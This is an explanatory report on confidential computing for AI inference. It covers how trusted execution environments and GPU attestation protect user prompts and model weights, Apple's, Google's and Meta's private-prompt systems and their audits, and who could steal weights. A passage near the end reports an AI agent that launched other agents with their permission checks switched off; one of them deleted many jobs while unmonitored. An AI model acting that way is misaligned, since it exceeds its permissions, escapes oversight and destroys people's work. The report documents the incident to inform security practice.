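# Confidential computing that protects user prompts and confidential computing that protects model weights

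## Two secrets in one computation

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that let a program run on a machine whose owner and administrators cannot read the program's data. The hardware can also prove to a remote party which program is running. Server processors had these features first, and NVIDIA brought them to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models, with its Hopper generation. Some AI companies use them to keep users' prompts (here including replies and attached files) from the company that runs the service. Others use them to protect a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company that made it.

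The prompt and the weights must both be readable in the same chip at the same time, because a model produces its reply by multiplying numbers derived from the prompt with the weights. The computation therefore needs full access to inputs, outputs and weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the security firm Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. Encryption on the disk and on the network does not protect the data during this computation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of NVIDIA's confidential computing system, notes that code and data must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory while the GPU works on them.

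Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on data that stays encrypted, but it cannot yet remove the problem at scale. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found it roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary use of a model. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still needed eight GPUs and 21.6 seconds just to process a prompt of 128 tokens (word fragments) with a small model of 8 billion parameters. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the server holds the weights unencrypted, so the system hides only prompts.

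Confidential computing leaves both secrets readable inside the chip and restricts who can reach them there.

### Three roles, often two companies

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties: the user, who supplies the prompt; the developer, who trained the model and owns the weights; and the host, who owns or runs the machines. The developer or the host is usually also the service operator, the company that offers the AI service to users. One company often fills two roles, which changes who counts as an outsider.

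| Arrangement | Companies that could read an unprotected prompt | Companies, besides the developer, that could copy unprotected weights |
|---|---|---|
| A developer runs its service on rented cloud machines | The developer and the cloud company | The cloud company |
| A cloud company sells access to another company's model through its own service, as on Amazon Bedrock | The cloud company | The cloud company |
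| A developer runs its service on machines it owns | The developer | None |
| A customer runs a developer's model on the customer's own premises | None besides the customer | The customer |

The last column leaves out the developer's own staff. An insider at the developer, meaning a person with legitimate access to the relevant systems, can threaten the weights in all four arrangements, including the one with no outside host.

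NVIDIA markets one product line for several of these rows. Its showcase customers include Apple, whose Private Cloud Compute is meant to keep prompts hidden from Apple itself. They also include Dell and SpaceXAI, which use the hardware to protect proprietary weights, along with business data, on customers' premises.

### Inside a trusted execution environment

The basic unit of confidential computing is the trusted execution environment (TEE), which the hardware isolates so that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, should be unable to read the TEE's memory. A TEE can hold a single process or a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, which are then called confidential virtual machines.

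The processor first isolates confidential virtual machines by using a separate encryption key for each one. Gu and colleagues describe an engine in the memory controller that encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to its private memory and decrypts it when the virtual machine reads it. The hypervisor, the host program that creates and schedules virtual machines, never holds that key, so an administrator who copies the memory gets ciphertext. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the hardware also detects attempts to corrupt the memory or replace it with an older version. Breakpoints and other debugging tools that would let an outsider watch the program run stop working.

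Isolation alone would protect a program that steals data just as well as a legitimate one. At start-up, the platform therefore computes a cryptographic hash of the boot code, the operating system and the program. This hash, called the measurement, is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the software. The measurement identifies the software but isn't evidence of its quality, so someone still has to read the source code, build the program from it and confirm that the result has the same hash.

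Next, the hardware signs a statement, called the attestation, that contains the measurement. A chain of certificates links the signing key to a root that the verifier already trusts, normally the chip's manufacturer. A host therefore cannot produce a valid attestation for software it is not running unless it has stolen or extracted such a key.

Finally, a remote party that holds a secret checks the signature and the certificates, compares the measurement with the value it expects, and only then sends the secret, encrypted so that only this TEE can read it. The attestation has to cover a public key that the TEE generated. Otherwise, a host could pass along a genuine attestation from an uncompromised TEE, attach its own public key, and read whatever arrived. *Confidential Computing Primer*, from the Canadian developer Cohere, describes a company product in which an independent verifier confirms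 that the attestation covers the key before the customer sends any data.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Cohere's *Security Model* describes one for a commercial service. Customers have to trust the build pipeline that produces the virtual machine's image, the software and policy inside that image, and their own computers. They don't have to trust Cohere, the cloud company, the load balancer or the network. Cohere publishes the source code for most of the trusted computing base, but some low-level firmware from the hardware vendor is closed source.

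A trusted computing base can turn out larger than its designers intended. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré describe a private chat prototype they built at Stanford, which was meant to require trust only in the chip makers, AMD and NVIDIA, and not in the cloud company. But they ran it on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the confidential machines contained closed-source virtual-machine code, so the demonstration also required trust in Azure, as they acknowledge.

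Confidential computing does not promise protection against every attack. Gu and colleagues exclude denial of service, since a host can always shut the machine down, and sophisticated physical attacks such as opening the chip package to probe its internal wiring. A bug in the protected program is inside the trusted computing base, and attestation does not detect it. Attestation identifies what the hardware loaded at launch, so a program with an exploitable flaw still has a valid measurement.

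### Bringing the GPU inside the boundary

A confidential virtual machine protects the main processor and its memory, but the model runs on GPUs, which connect to the processor over a link (PCIe) that the host can tap. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to extend this protection to the GPUs.

In the first, the GPU has its own protection. NVIDIA's version works only with a confidential virtual machine, so there are two TEEs joined by an encrypted link. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the procedure on an H100, the main Hopper product. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive from it a separate key for each kind of traffic. To load weights or a prompt, the virtual machine encrypts the data and places it in a buffer that the host can see. An engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks it and decrypts it into a protected region of GPU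 memory.

A hardware firewall keeps the host out of that region and hides most of the GPU's control registers. When Gu and colleagues read the whole register space as an attacker would, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values. No public documentation explains what each one does.

The GPU also produces an attestation. NVIDIA burns a unique secret into each chip at the factory. At start-up, the GPU combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a signing key, which it uses to sign a report of 64 measurement records. A verifier compares these records with reference values from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a procedure in which a remote service checks the GPU's report together with measurements from the Intel or AMD processor. Secrets such as a model's decryption key are released only after this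 evidence passes.

Hopper lacks protections that matter for large models, which need several GPUs at once. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100, a Hopper GPU, encrypts neither its own memory nor the direct NVLink connections between GPUs, and that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. Blackwell systems support up to eight GPUs in confidential mode. NVIDIA describes its current Rubin generation as a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

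Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, measured a throughput loss of about 1 to 3% on well-configured Blackwell servers, compared with 30 to 40% with stock software. They assumed that the hardware was secure. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, though its own benchmark of a large Qwen model shows throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the load. Even a 30 to 40% loss is small compared with the ten-thousandfold slowdown of homomorphic encryption.

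The second way is to attach an ordinary GPU to a protected virtual machine. The processor or hypervisor can restrict GPU access to the TEE, or the designers can treat the entire virtual machine, including the GPU, as the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight", because data passes unencrypted from processor to GPU, and something else must still isolate the GPU's memory and disable debugging. Treating the entire virtual machine as the TEE also adds its operating system and services to the attack surface.

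### One machine, two checks

Suppose a clinic wants a summary of a patient's letter from a model whose developer rents GPUs from a cloud company.

The developer's check happens before the clinic connects. The cloud company stores the weights in encrypted form. When a machine starts, its confidential virtual machine sends the processor's and the GPU's attestations to the developer's key-release service, which releases decryption keys under a fixed policy. The service confirms that the chips are genuine, confidential mode is on, and the measurement matches the inference program the developer approved. It then encrypts the weight key with the public key in the attestation, and the weights can be decrypted inside the TEE. The cloud company carries all of these messages but has only encrypted copies of the weights and their key.

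When the clinic connects, its software can follow the sequence of the Stanford prototype. The software generates a new key pair for the session, agrees on a shared secret with the TEE, and requests attestations from the processor and the GPU. It compares the virtual machine's measurement with a published value and, if they match, sends the encrypted letter. The TEE decrypts the letter, runs the model, and encrypts the summary before sending it back. Biderman and colleagues found that attestation added 2 to 6 seconds at the start of a chat. Google Cloud offers a similar sequence in two software libraries, one for the client and one for the inference server.

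In both cases, the hardware signed a statement about what was running, and somebody compared that statement with an expected value before releasing a secret. But the developer's check had to protect the weights only from the cloud company, while the clinic's has to protect its prompts from both the cloud company and the developer, who wrote the program. The developer knows its own code and can approve a hash without showing the code to anyone. For the clinic, a matching measurement proves only that the developer is running the program it said it would run. If that program copied every prompt into a log, both checks would still pass, and the clinic would learn of the log only if it, or someone it trusts, could inspect the code.

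Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* uses the term "mutual attestation" for a system that satisfies both the user and the developer. The name is a little misleading, since both examine the same machine, for different reasons, rather than attesting to each other.

### Independent aspects

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish the "confidential data aspect", which keeps the model's inputs and outputs secret, from the "confidential model aspect", which keeps its weights and architecture secret. They describe the two aspects as "independent of each other, but not mutually exclusive", and say that their different characteristics and data paths "require separate designs".

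Either secret can be protected without the other. The paper describes a service that decrypts prompts as they arrive and forwards them in readable form to a TEE that guards the weights, which protects the weights from the host but leaves the prompts exposed. In the Stanford demonstration, the TEE had only the conversation to protect, because it ran Gemma 3, whose weights Google publishes for anyone to download.

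Prompts and weights need separate designs because they enter the system differently and stay for different lengths of time. A prompt arrives from outside, is often used for a single reply, and can then be discarded, although some services also cache prompts or fetch stored documents to go with them. Weights exist before any user connects and stay in service as long as the model does, so they need encrypted storage, a key, and a rule about which machines may have the key. They are also handled outside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their paper to inference and warn that insecure backups, which inference hardware cannot protect, could defeat the weights' confidentiality.

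*private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes a more optimistic view. It argues that once a developer encrypts its weights so that only the private cloud can decrypt them, stealing them "requires breaking the same protections that secure user queries". If so, a developer that builds a good system for private prompts also gets most of its weight security. The clinic example gives some reason to doubt this, because the two checks had little in common beyond their hardware.

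Two questions therefore need separate answers: which of the protections that companies claim for prompts also hold for the weights, and which published designs address theft of the weights by a host or by the developer's own staff?

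## How deployed systems keep prompts from the companies that run them

Apple, Google and Meta each run a service that processes users' prompts on servers, and each company promises that it cannot read them. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on data from users' devices, such as messages and photos. Meta's Private Processing lets people use a language model to summarize or draft WhatsApp messages, which end-to-end encryption normally keeps Meta from reading.

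These designs treat the service operator as a possible attacker, along with anyone who breaks into its systems. Apple published its design first, in 2024, and Meta later set several of the same goals under the same names.

### One request through Private Cloud Compute

Suppose someone asks an iPhone to summarize a long email thread, and the task needs a larger model than the phone can run. In the design described in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone builds a request from the prompt, the name of the model and some settings. It then has to find a server, which Apple calls a node, without revealing whose phone it is.

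The phone therefore uses the Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP) protocol to contact the service through a relay that another company operates. The relay receives the phone's internet address but cannot read the request, and Apple's servers receive the request without the address.

Apple has to turn away devices that aren't entitled to use the service, but an ordinary login would identify the user, so the phone presents a single-use credential based on RSA blind signatures. In simplified form, the signer has a public key (N, e) and a private exponent d, and all arithmetic is modulo N. The phone picks a random token m and a random number r, and sends the signer m·rᵉ, which reveals nothing about m. The signer raises this to the power d and returns mᵈ·r. The phone divides by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on a token that the signer has never seen. When the phone later presents the token, Apple can check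 the signature but cannot tell which phone requested it.

Apple's load balancer, the system that spreads requests across nodes, can read only the credential and the information it needs for routing, such as the requested model. It returns a short list of nodes that are likely to be free. The phone checks each node's attestation and compares the measurements with a transparency log, which is a public, append-only list of software that Apple has released. The phone then encrypts the request only to the nodes that match. The load balancer and gateways forward the request but have no key to decrypt it. A node decrypts the prompt, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the user's data.

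### Apple's five requirements

Apple set five requirements for the system, and most of the engineering behind them is invisible in the path of a single request.

Stateless computation means that a node uses a prompt only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards, including in logs. The program that runs the model deletes a request's data after completing the request. The node also periodically recycles the memory areas that handle user data, in case any data has stayed there by mistake. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in Apple's chips, encrypts the node's data volume with random keys. It never saves these keys and replaces them at every restart, which makes anything already on the volume unreadable.

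The security firm Trail of Bits pointed out in *PCC* (2024) that this promise can hold only if the system runs models and does not train them, since training inherently retains data. Apple mentions only running models. Apple has since loosened its idea of statelessness a little. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' policy documents, recorded a new chapter in Apple's Security Guide for the system about a "Multi-Turn Agent", which carries on a conversation over one connection with "bounded cross-request state".

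Technology upholds enforceable guarantees, so they don't depend on staff following a policy. Apple warns that a load balancer that decrypts traffic could log thousands of users' requests during troubleshooting, so Apple gives such components no keys. The node can run only code on a list that Apple has signed for that machine. The Secure Enclave loads the list at start-up, and nobody can add to it while the node is running. The Secure Enclave also protects the keys that decrypt requests, so an attacker cannot copy them to another machine.

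The ban on privileged runtime access is meant to keep prompts from Apple's own administrators. Cloud companies normally let their engineers log in to a live server during an outage, and an engineer who backs up data that way can copy prompts by accident. Apple left remote shells, debugging tools and general-purpose logging out of the node's software. Only logs and metrics that Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave the machine.

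Non-targetability means an attacker who controls some machines cannot steer a chosen user's requests to them. Apple assumes a sophisticated attacker with physical access might extract data from a node, so it tries to make such attacks expensive to repeat and useless for targeting a particular user. During manufacturing, Apple takes high-resolution images of each node's components, seals the server and activates a tamper switch. The node receives the certificate that phones require only after several teams check the hardware again at the data center while an outside observer watches.

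The relay and the anonymous credential hide the user's identity from the load balancer, so it cannot be used to send a chosen person's requests to a compromised node. Each phone also encrypts its request to only a few nodes, so one compromised node can decrypt only a small share of the traffic. An attacker would have to compromise both the outside relay and Apple's load balancer to steer requests by internet address.

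Outside auditors examine part of this arrangement. Apple publishes quarterly reports on how it prepares and protects the nodes, and the latest one listed covers the year to April 30, 2026. The auditors state that they give no opinion on Apple's AI services themselves.

Verifiable transparency requires that researchers can inspect the software and confirm that it is what runs in production. Apple promises to publish every production software image within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant update becomes available, if sooner. Because phones reject nodes whose measurements are missing from the log, Apple cannot secretly run a modified version unless it also changes what phones accept. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, a later Apple post, announced a virtual node that researchers can run on a Mac, source code for some components, and rewards of up to $1 million for serious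 flaws. *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple Private* (Belfiore, August 2026) reported that Apple had paid $150,000 for a flaw in a node's start-up checks that let a researcher divert data connected with AI requests.

### Private Cloud Compute on Google's machines

Until 2026, Apple designed the chips, wrote the operating system and ran the data centers for Private Cloud Compute. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some new workloads would run on Google Cloud. Apple had used the technology behind Google's Gemini models to build its next generation of models, and the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and the use of software tools, needed NVIDIA GPUs. Because Google would host these workloads, the system had to keep prompts from Google as well as Apple.

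The five requirements stayed the same, but Apple had to meet them with other companies' hardware: Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode, and Google's Titan security chip. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google's account of the work, describes the result as a serving platform that Apple and Google built together.

Apple counts the host's firmware and operating system as part of the trusted computing base, along with everything inside the confidential virtual machine. It applies the same rules to all of it, including public inspection and the ban on privileged access. Apple did not want to rely on hardware alone to keep the host's software out of the virtual machine, because an attacker with high privileges on the host might still learn something through side channels such as timing or memory-access patterns.

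Apple also could not photograph and seal Google's servers in its own factories. To guard against supply-chain tampering, it keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the fleet. Where a compromised component could leak user data, the software's attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so stealing one vendor's signing key would not be enough to make a fake machine look genuine. This protection matters particularly because Google hosts the servers and also makes one of the security chips.

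Inside each machine, a dedicated process handles incoming network data first, and a separate confidential virtual machine with no outside inputs holds the attested keys. Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved, so Google cannot substitute its own version.

The system is still partly a plan. Apple said in June that it would move gradually towards the full set of protections during a summer preview, and that Apple would update the Security Guide later in the year. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that the service was still in preview, that Apple's own machines were still running in parallel, and that the companies had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions it used.

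As of early December 2026, Apple does not appear to have announced that the full protections are in place or that the promised update has arrived. ConductAtlas recorded a reorganized contents page for the guide, with chapters on agents, image generation and speech. No chapter title mentions Google Cloud, but this is weak evidence because an existing chapter could still cover it. For now, the protections on Google Cloud are better documented as commitments than as features of the running service.

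### Google's chain of trust

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service in which ordinary servers run in AMD-based TEEs and pass requests to Google's custom AI chips, called TPUs. The TPUs run on what Google calls a "hardened TPU platform", which has no remote shell. Google says the platform's protections are comparable to those of a typical TEE.

The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system at Google's request. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) traces a request from the phone to a frontend server, then to a server that chooses a TPU platform, and then to the model. Before the reply goes back, another protected server filters it for policy violations and copyrighted material.

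The phone recognizes the frontend by a public key built into the phone's software. The matching private key stays in Keystore, Google's internal system for storing keys. When a request arrives, Keystore decrypts data for the frontend only if the frontend presents a token from Borg Prime, the central orchestrator for all tasks on Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token only after it checks the frontend's attestation. The servers behind the frontend authenticate to one another with similar tokens.

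The phone therefore relies on Google's internal systems to check the frontend's attestation, whereas an iPhone itself compares measurements with a public log. Google published hashes of the server software in a ledger in 2025, but Anderson and colleagues found that only Google and auditors it gave internal access could check whether anyone had compromised the components.

Google hides users' identities in much the same way as Apple. A separate server checks that the device is genuine and signs a blinded token. The device then connects through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, so the inference servers receive neither the user's IP address nor the device's identity. The relay cannot read the prompt. If Google and the relay company cooperated, they could link a prompt to its sender, although this would breach the relay company's contract.

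#### The NCC Group review

Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work between spring and autumn 2025. They gave 21 days to the architecture, 20 to the cryptography of the attested connections, 44 to selected components such as the relay and the software ledger, and 15 to the public report. They did not review the AMD-based confidential computing platform, the phone apps, or the implementation of the protocol that encrypts traffic between Google's servers, though they checked whether the servers used that protocol correctly.

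Within this scope, the consultants had good but incomplete access. They could not look at crash data themselves, so Google showed them by screen share that a deliberately crashed program left no copy of its memory. They took what they called a "light-touch" look at more than 370 internal services that the system could contact.

The public report lists eleven findings, of which three are medium risk, four are low risk and four are informational. Two of the medium-risk findings would let an attacker exhaust a server's resources, which threatens availability but not privacy. The third concerns the timing of the several steps a phone takes to obtain its token and connect before it sends a prompt. If only one person used the service during that interval, Google could infer who had sent the prompt. A person who regularly uploads unusually large documents might also stand out over time. Google replied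 that the volume of other traffic makes such matching difficult, and Anderson and colleagues understood that a mitigation was under development.

Their main conclusion is that a rogue administrator should be unable to get user data, even with control of the hypervisor on any number of internal servers, because no single insider can compromise Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware to the necessary extent. Google "as a whole organization" could still decide to expose the data. It could make Borg Prime issue fraudulent tokens to a modified frontend that sends a copy of every prompt elsewhere. The only remaining protection would then be the relay, which makes it hard to pick out one person.

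Anderson and colleagues consider this power unavoidable, since the company that designs a chip can always build in a hidden way to extract data. That argument is sound for hardware, including Apple's own chips, but less convincing for Borg Prime. Fraudulent tokens require no change to a chip, and a phone that checked the frontend's measurement against a public log would reject a modified frontend unless Google had logged that version too.

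In September 2026, Google revised its technical brief, released the results of an outside audit and published a log, meant to resist tampering, of its server software (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*). Devices will be able to verify the software before they send personal data.

The same announcement, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026), introduces a plan to keep users' context between tasks. Until now, the service has erased all context when a task ends. Under the plan, Google will store each user's context in encrypted form, and only the user's devices will hold the keys. When a model needs the context, the device will connect to a TEE, which will temporarily decrypt the data, answer the request, save anything new and encrypt it again. Like weights, prompts would then need encrypted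 storage and a key, but the key would stay with the user.

### Meta's Private Processing

Meta's design is closer to Apple's, but it uses AMD processors with SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which anyone can buy. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes the request path.

WhatsApp first obtains an anonymous credential showing that the user is entitled to use the service. It then sends an encrypted connection request through an OHTTP relay run by Fastly. Meta's gateway checks the credential and selects a confidential virtual machine without identifying the user.

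The phone sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The virtual machine generates a new key pair and obtains an attestation from the AMD processor that covers both the public key and the nonce. The phone checks the attestation's signature against AMD's root key. It also checks that the software appears in a log signed by Cloudflare and that Meta has not revoked that software. If all the checks pass, the phone sends the messages over a connection that only this virtual machine can decrypt. The virtual machine passes them to the virtual machines that run the models, over links that also require attestation.

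Once the phone has a virtual machine, some features bypass the relay and send their traffic directly over Meta's network, which can reveal the user's internet address to Meta. Meta then relies on random selection of later connections, strict limits on retries and a minimum number of machines to choose from. The user's words can also leave the protected environment when the model searches the web, because it sends a query of up to 100 characters through Meta's systems in readable form. Users can turn this off.

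#### What the auditors found

Trail of Bits put 12 weeks of effort into reviewing the system before launch. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and twelve informational. Several of them show how a system with genuine TEEs and a genuine relay can still fail to protect its users.

One problem was how phones got the gateway's public key, which they use to encrypt requests before handing them to the relay. According to *Writing Help*, from the German news site heise online, phones originally got this key directly from Meta. Meta could have given one person a unique key and used it to identify that person's requests, even though the relay had removed the internet address. In their full report for Trail of Bits, Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in how keys for the anonymous credentials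 were rotated. Meta now distributes both sets of keys through Fastly, so that it cannot choose which user gets which key.

The missing nonce was more serious. The attestation originally contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the phone. Trail of Bits explained in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that an attacker who broke into a TEE once could save its attestation and encryption keys and reuse them indefinitely. Phones would have kept accepting the old attestation as proof that they were talking to a protected machine. A fresh nonce for each connection prevents this because a saved attestation doesn't contain the new nonce.

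Two other findings concerned the processor. Compromised firmware could have misreported its patch level, so the phone now reads the level from a certificate that AMD signs and compares it with a minimum in WhatsApp's code. According to heise online, Trail of Bits also found that the attestation could come from any suitable AMD processor, including a compromised one that Meta didn't own. The current white paper lists "authorized host identities" among the items that Meta logs, which appears to close this gap.

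CyberInsider (2026) reported that Meta addressed all 28 issues before release. The white paper confirms specific changes to the relay keys and the nonce. "Addressed" may cover a range of responses to the other issues, nearly half of which were only informational.

NCC Group separately reviewed the same service and reported 21 findings. One was that the host could have attached unnecessary network interfaces to the confidential virtual machine and used them to take data out. NCC Group (2025) also noted that the service's guarantees depend mainly on AMD and NVIDIA technology that is relatively new and has an imperfect record.

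Users still have to trust Meta about how it builds its software. Meta says that it builds the virtual machines in restricted environments, records where each component came from and requires more than one person to review changes. It releases the finished binaries to eligible researchers, but NCC Group says that full transparency would require every file and binary to be open source and covered by attestation.

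### What the companies promise about weights

All three companies explain in detail how they keep prompts secret, but their technical documents contain almost nothing about keeping weights secret.

| System | Encryption of stored model files | Publication of the weights | Secrecy from staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute, Apple's machines | Not mentioned | No promise for production models; researchers get demonstration models | Not mentioned |
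| Private Cloud Compute, Google Cloud | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, although Apple will publish all binaries | Not mentioned, for either company's staff |
| Google Private AI Compute (2025 documents) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; Google publishes hashes of application binaries | Not mentioned |
| Meta Private Processing | Not mentioned | No; the log contains only a hash of the model | Not mentioned |

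Apple comes closest to promising to protect its models when it says that code and "model assets" on a node have the same integrity protection. That protection prevents someone from swapping or altering a model without detection, but not from reading or copying it. Apple offers bounties for accessing users' data and running unauthorized code, but its published bounty categories do not mention model theft.

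Meta classifies its models as "private", meaning that it maintains the model files internally and, unlike its binaries, does not release them to outside researchers. A phone can still confirm that the virtual machine loaded a model whose hash is in the log. Meta's threat model does not list weights among its main assets, which are users' messages, followed by the trusted computing base, the host and its hardware, and cryptographic keys.

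The hardware gives the weights some protection as a side effect. Memory encryption and the GPU's firewall protect models and prompts in the same way, and Meta says that NVIDIA's features help safeguard both on the GPU. A host administrator who cannot read a prompt in a running TEE should not be able to read the weights there either. But the model files have to be loaded from outside the TEE, and none of the companies says that the files arrive encrypted or that a key-release service controls who can decrypt them.

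This omission makes sense in a design for private prompts. A user's device can withhold a prompt until the server has passed a check, but the company already has the weights. It trained the model and needs the original files to test, improve and deploy later versions. Even if it encrypted the copy on its inference servers to keep its own staff out, it would still have both the key and the original. Preventing Meta's engineers from copying the model also wouldn't make users' messages any safer.

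A company has reasons to hide weights from individual employees, any of whom might steal them. To do this, it must limit who can approve the release of a key and who can reach copies of the weights in training and storage, and a user's phone cannot enforce either limit.

Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud is the only case here in which the host and the service operator are different companies, so the weights might need protecting from the host. But it is unclear whether Google counts as an outsider. NVIDIA says Apple and Google custom-built the models together. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that when one organization adapts another's model with its own data, the one that adapted it may be the owner. Apple has not said who owns these weights, whether Google already has a copy, or whether the TEEs are meant to keep Google from making one.

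## Who could steal the weights

The people best placed to copy a model's weights usually have a legitimate reason to work with them or with the machines that hold them. Technicians at the hosting company replace broken parts, administrators manage the servers, and the developer's own engineers load the files. A protection that stops one of these people may not stop another, so the table groups possible thieves by the access they start with.

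| Possible thief | Access at the start | Do private-prompt systems consider an equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| An outside intruder | None, so the intruder has to steal a login, exploit a software flaw or compromise a supplier | Yes |
| One employee of the host | Can touch or administer the machines, but has no permission to read the weights | Yes, administrators and technicians should be unable to read prompts |
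| The host acting as a company | Controls the buildings, the hardware, the host software and the records of who went in | Yes for Apple's workloads on Google Cloud; elsewhere the host is usually the service operator itself |
| A customer running the model on its own machines | Owns the hardware and can spend as long with it as it likes | No, because the prompts are the customer's own |
| One employee of the developer | May be able to read the weights, change the code that handles them or approve other people's access | Yes, where the developer also runs the service |
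| The developer acting as a company | Owns the weights and holds the original files | Yes, where the developer also runs the service; this is the main adversary |

Apple, Google and Meta built their private-prompt systems largely to restrict what the company itself can see. Weight protection does not need that restriction, because a developer cannot steal weights it already owns. The developer's leaders could still misuse a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers stop even their chief executives from getting around the rules on internal use. But encrypting the weights would not enforce such rules, because people can misuse a model without copying it.

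When a customer runs a model on its own servers, the developer needs to protect the weights from the customer. A hospital, for example, has little reason to hide its prompts from the server operator, because it runs the servers itself. But it also holds the weights, the developer's most valuable file, in a server room where the developer has no staff, perhaps for years.

The categories also overlap. An intruder who takes over an engineer's account gets all of that engineer's access, so a developer that trusts its staff completely also weakens its defense against outsiders.

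AI systems may belong in the table too. Anthropic's policy counts them as insiders alongside people when describing how the company monitors its own AI development. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes a case in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. These agents were not monitored, and Anthropic learned of them only because of the deletions. The incident involved lost work rather than stolen weights, but it shows that an agent can have an employee's access without being monitored.

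### One secret in many copies

The weights are the same wherever the model runs, so a thief needs to steal them only once and can choose the least protected place. A stolen prompt exposes one user, so someone who wants everybody's prompts has to keep stealing them from many machines.

A thief may have many places to steal a model's weights from. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it served its main Claude models directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Older models were still available through all four routes, and some were capable enough to need the same protection as the newest ones. A version for national security work ran in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds.

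Theft of the weights is also permanent, whereas a company can cut off unauthorized use of its service. In April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a software flaw to get an API key, a credential for sending requests to models. The key gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody had accessed the weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, canceling the key would not have ended their access, because they could have run the model on their own machines.

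Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only by invitation, while Fable 5 comes with broader classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. A thief who copied the weights from a server running Fable 5 would have the model behind both products, without any classifiers.

A leaked prompt, like leaked weights, cannot be recalled, but a service can limit the damage by keeping each prompt briefly and in few places. A developer can do this with weights only up to a point, because it needs them for training and testing, and its researchers and engineers need them to study the model's behavior and reproduce faults. Apple could leave remote shells and debugging tools out of its servers because nobody at Apple needs to see a user's prompt to keep the service running. A developer that shut everyone out of its weights in the same way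 could not train the next version.

A developer can make access to the weights slower and more visible, for example by having a second person inspect every command that touches them, but this takes time away from research. The developer therefore has a commercial reason to allow more access than its security team would like.

The size of model weights helps the defender, because someone may notice such a large transfer of data out of a building. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", whereas a prompt usually fits in a short message.

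According to ai.rud.is's summary of Anthropic's August report, developers are closing off ways to get at a model's abilities without stealing its weights. They check customers' identities more strictly, keep records for longer, and make it harder to train a copycat model on the original's answers. Each of these steps makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

### RAND's five security levels

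*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the US research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attack that a system can probably withstand. Developers often use this scale to describe the attackers they hope to stop.

| Level | Strongest attack the system can probably withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals, with moderate effort or no particular target |
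| SL3 | Operations by cybercrime syndicates, and theft by insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the world's leading cyber institutions, chiefly state intelligence services |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

An SL4 attacker is comparable to about 100 skilled people working for a year with up to $10 million and state resources such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. An SL5 attacker has perhaps 1,000 people, some with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known, and up to $1 billion. RAND judged in 2024 that defending against an SL5 attacker was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

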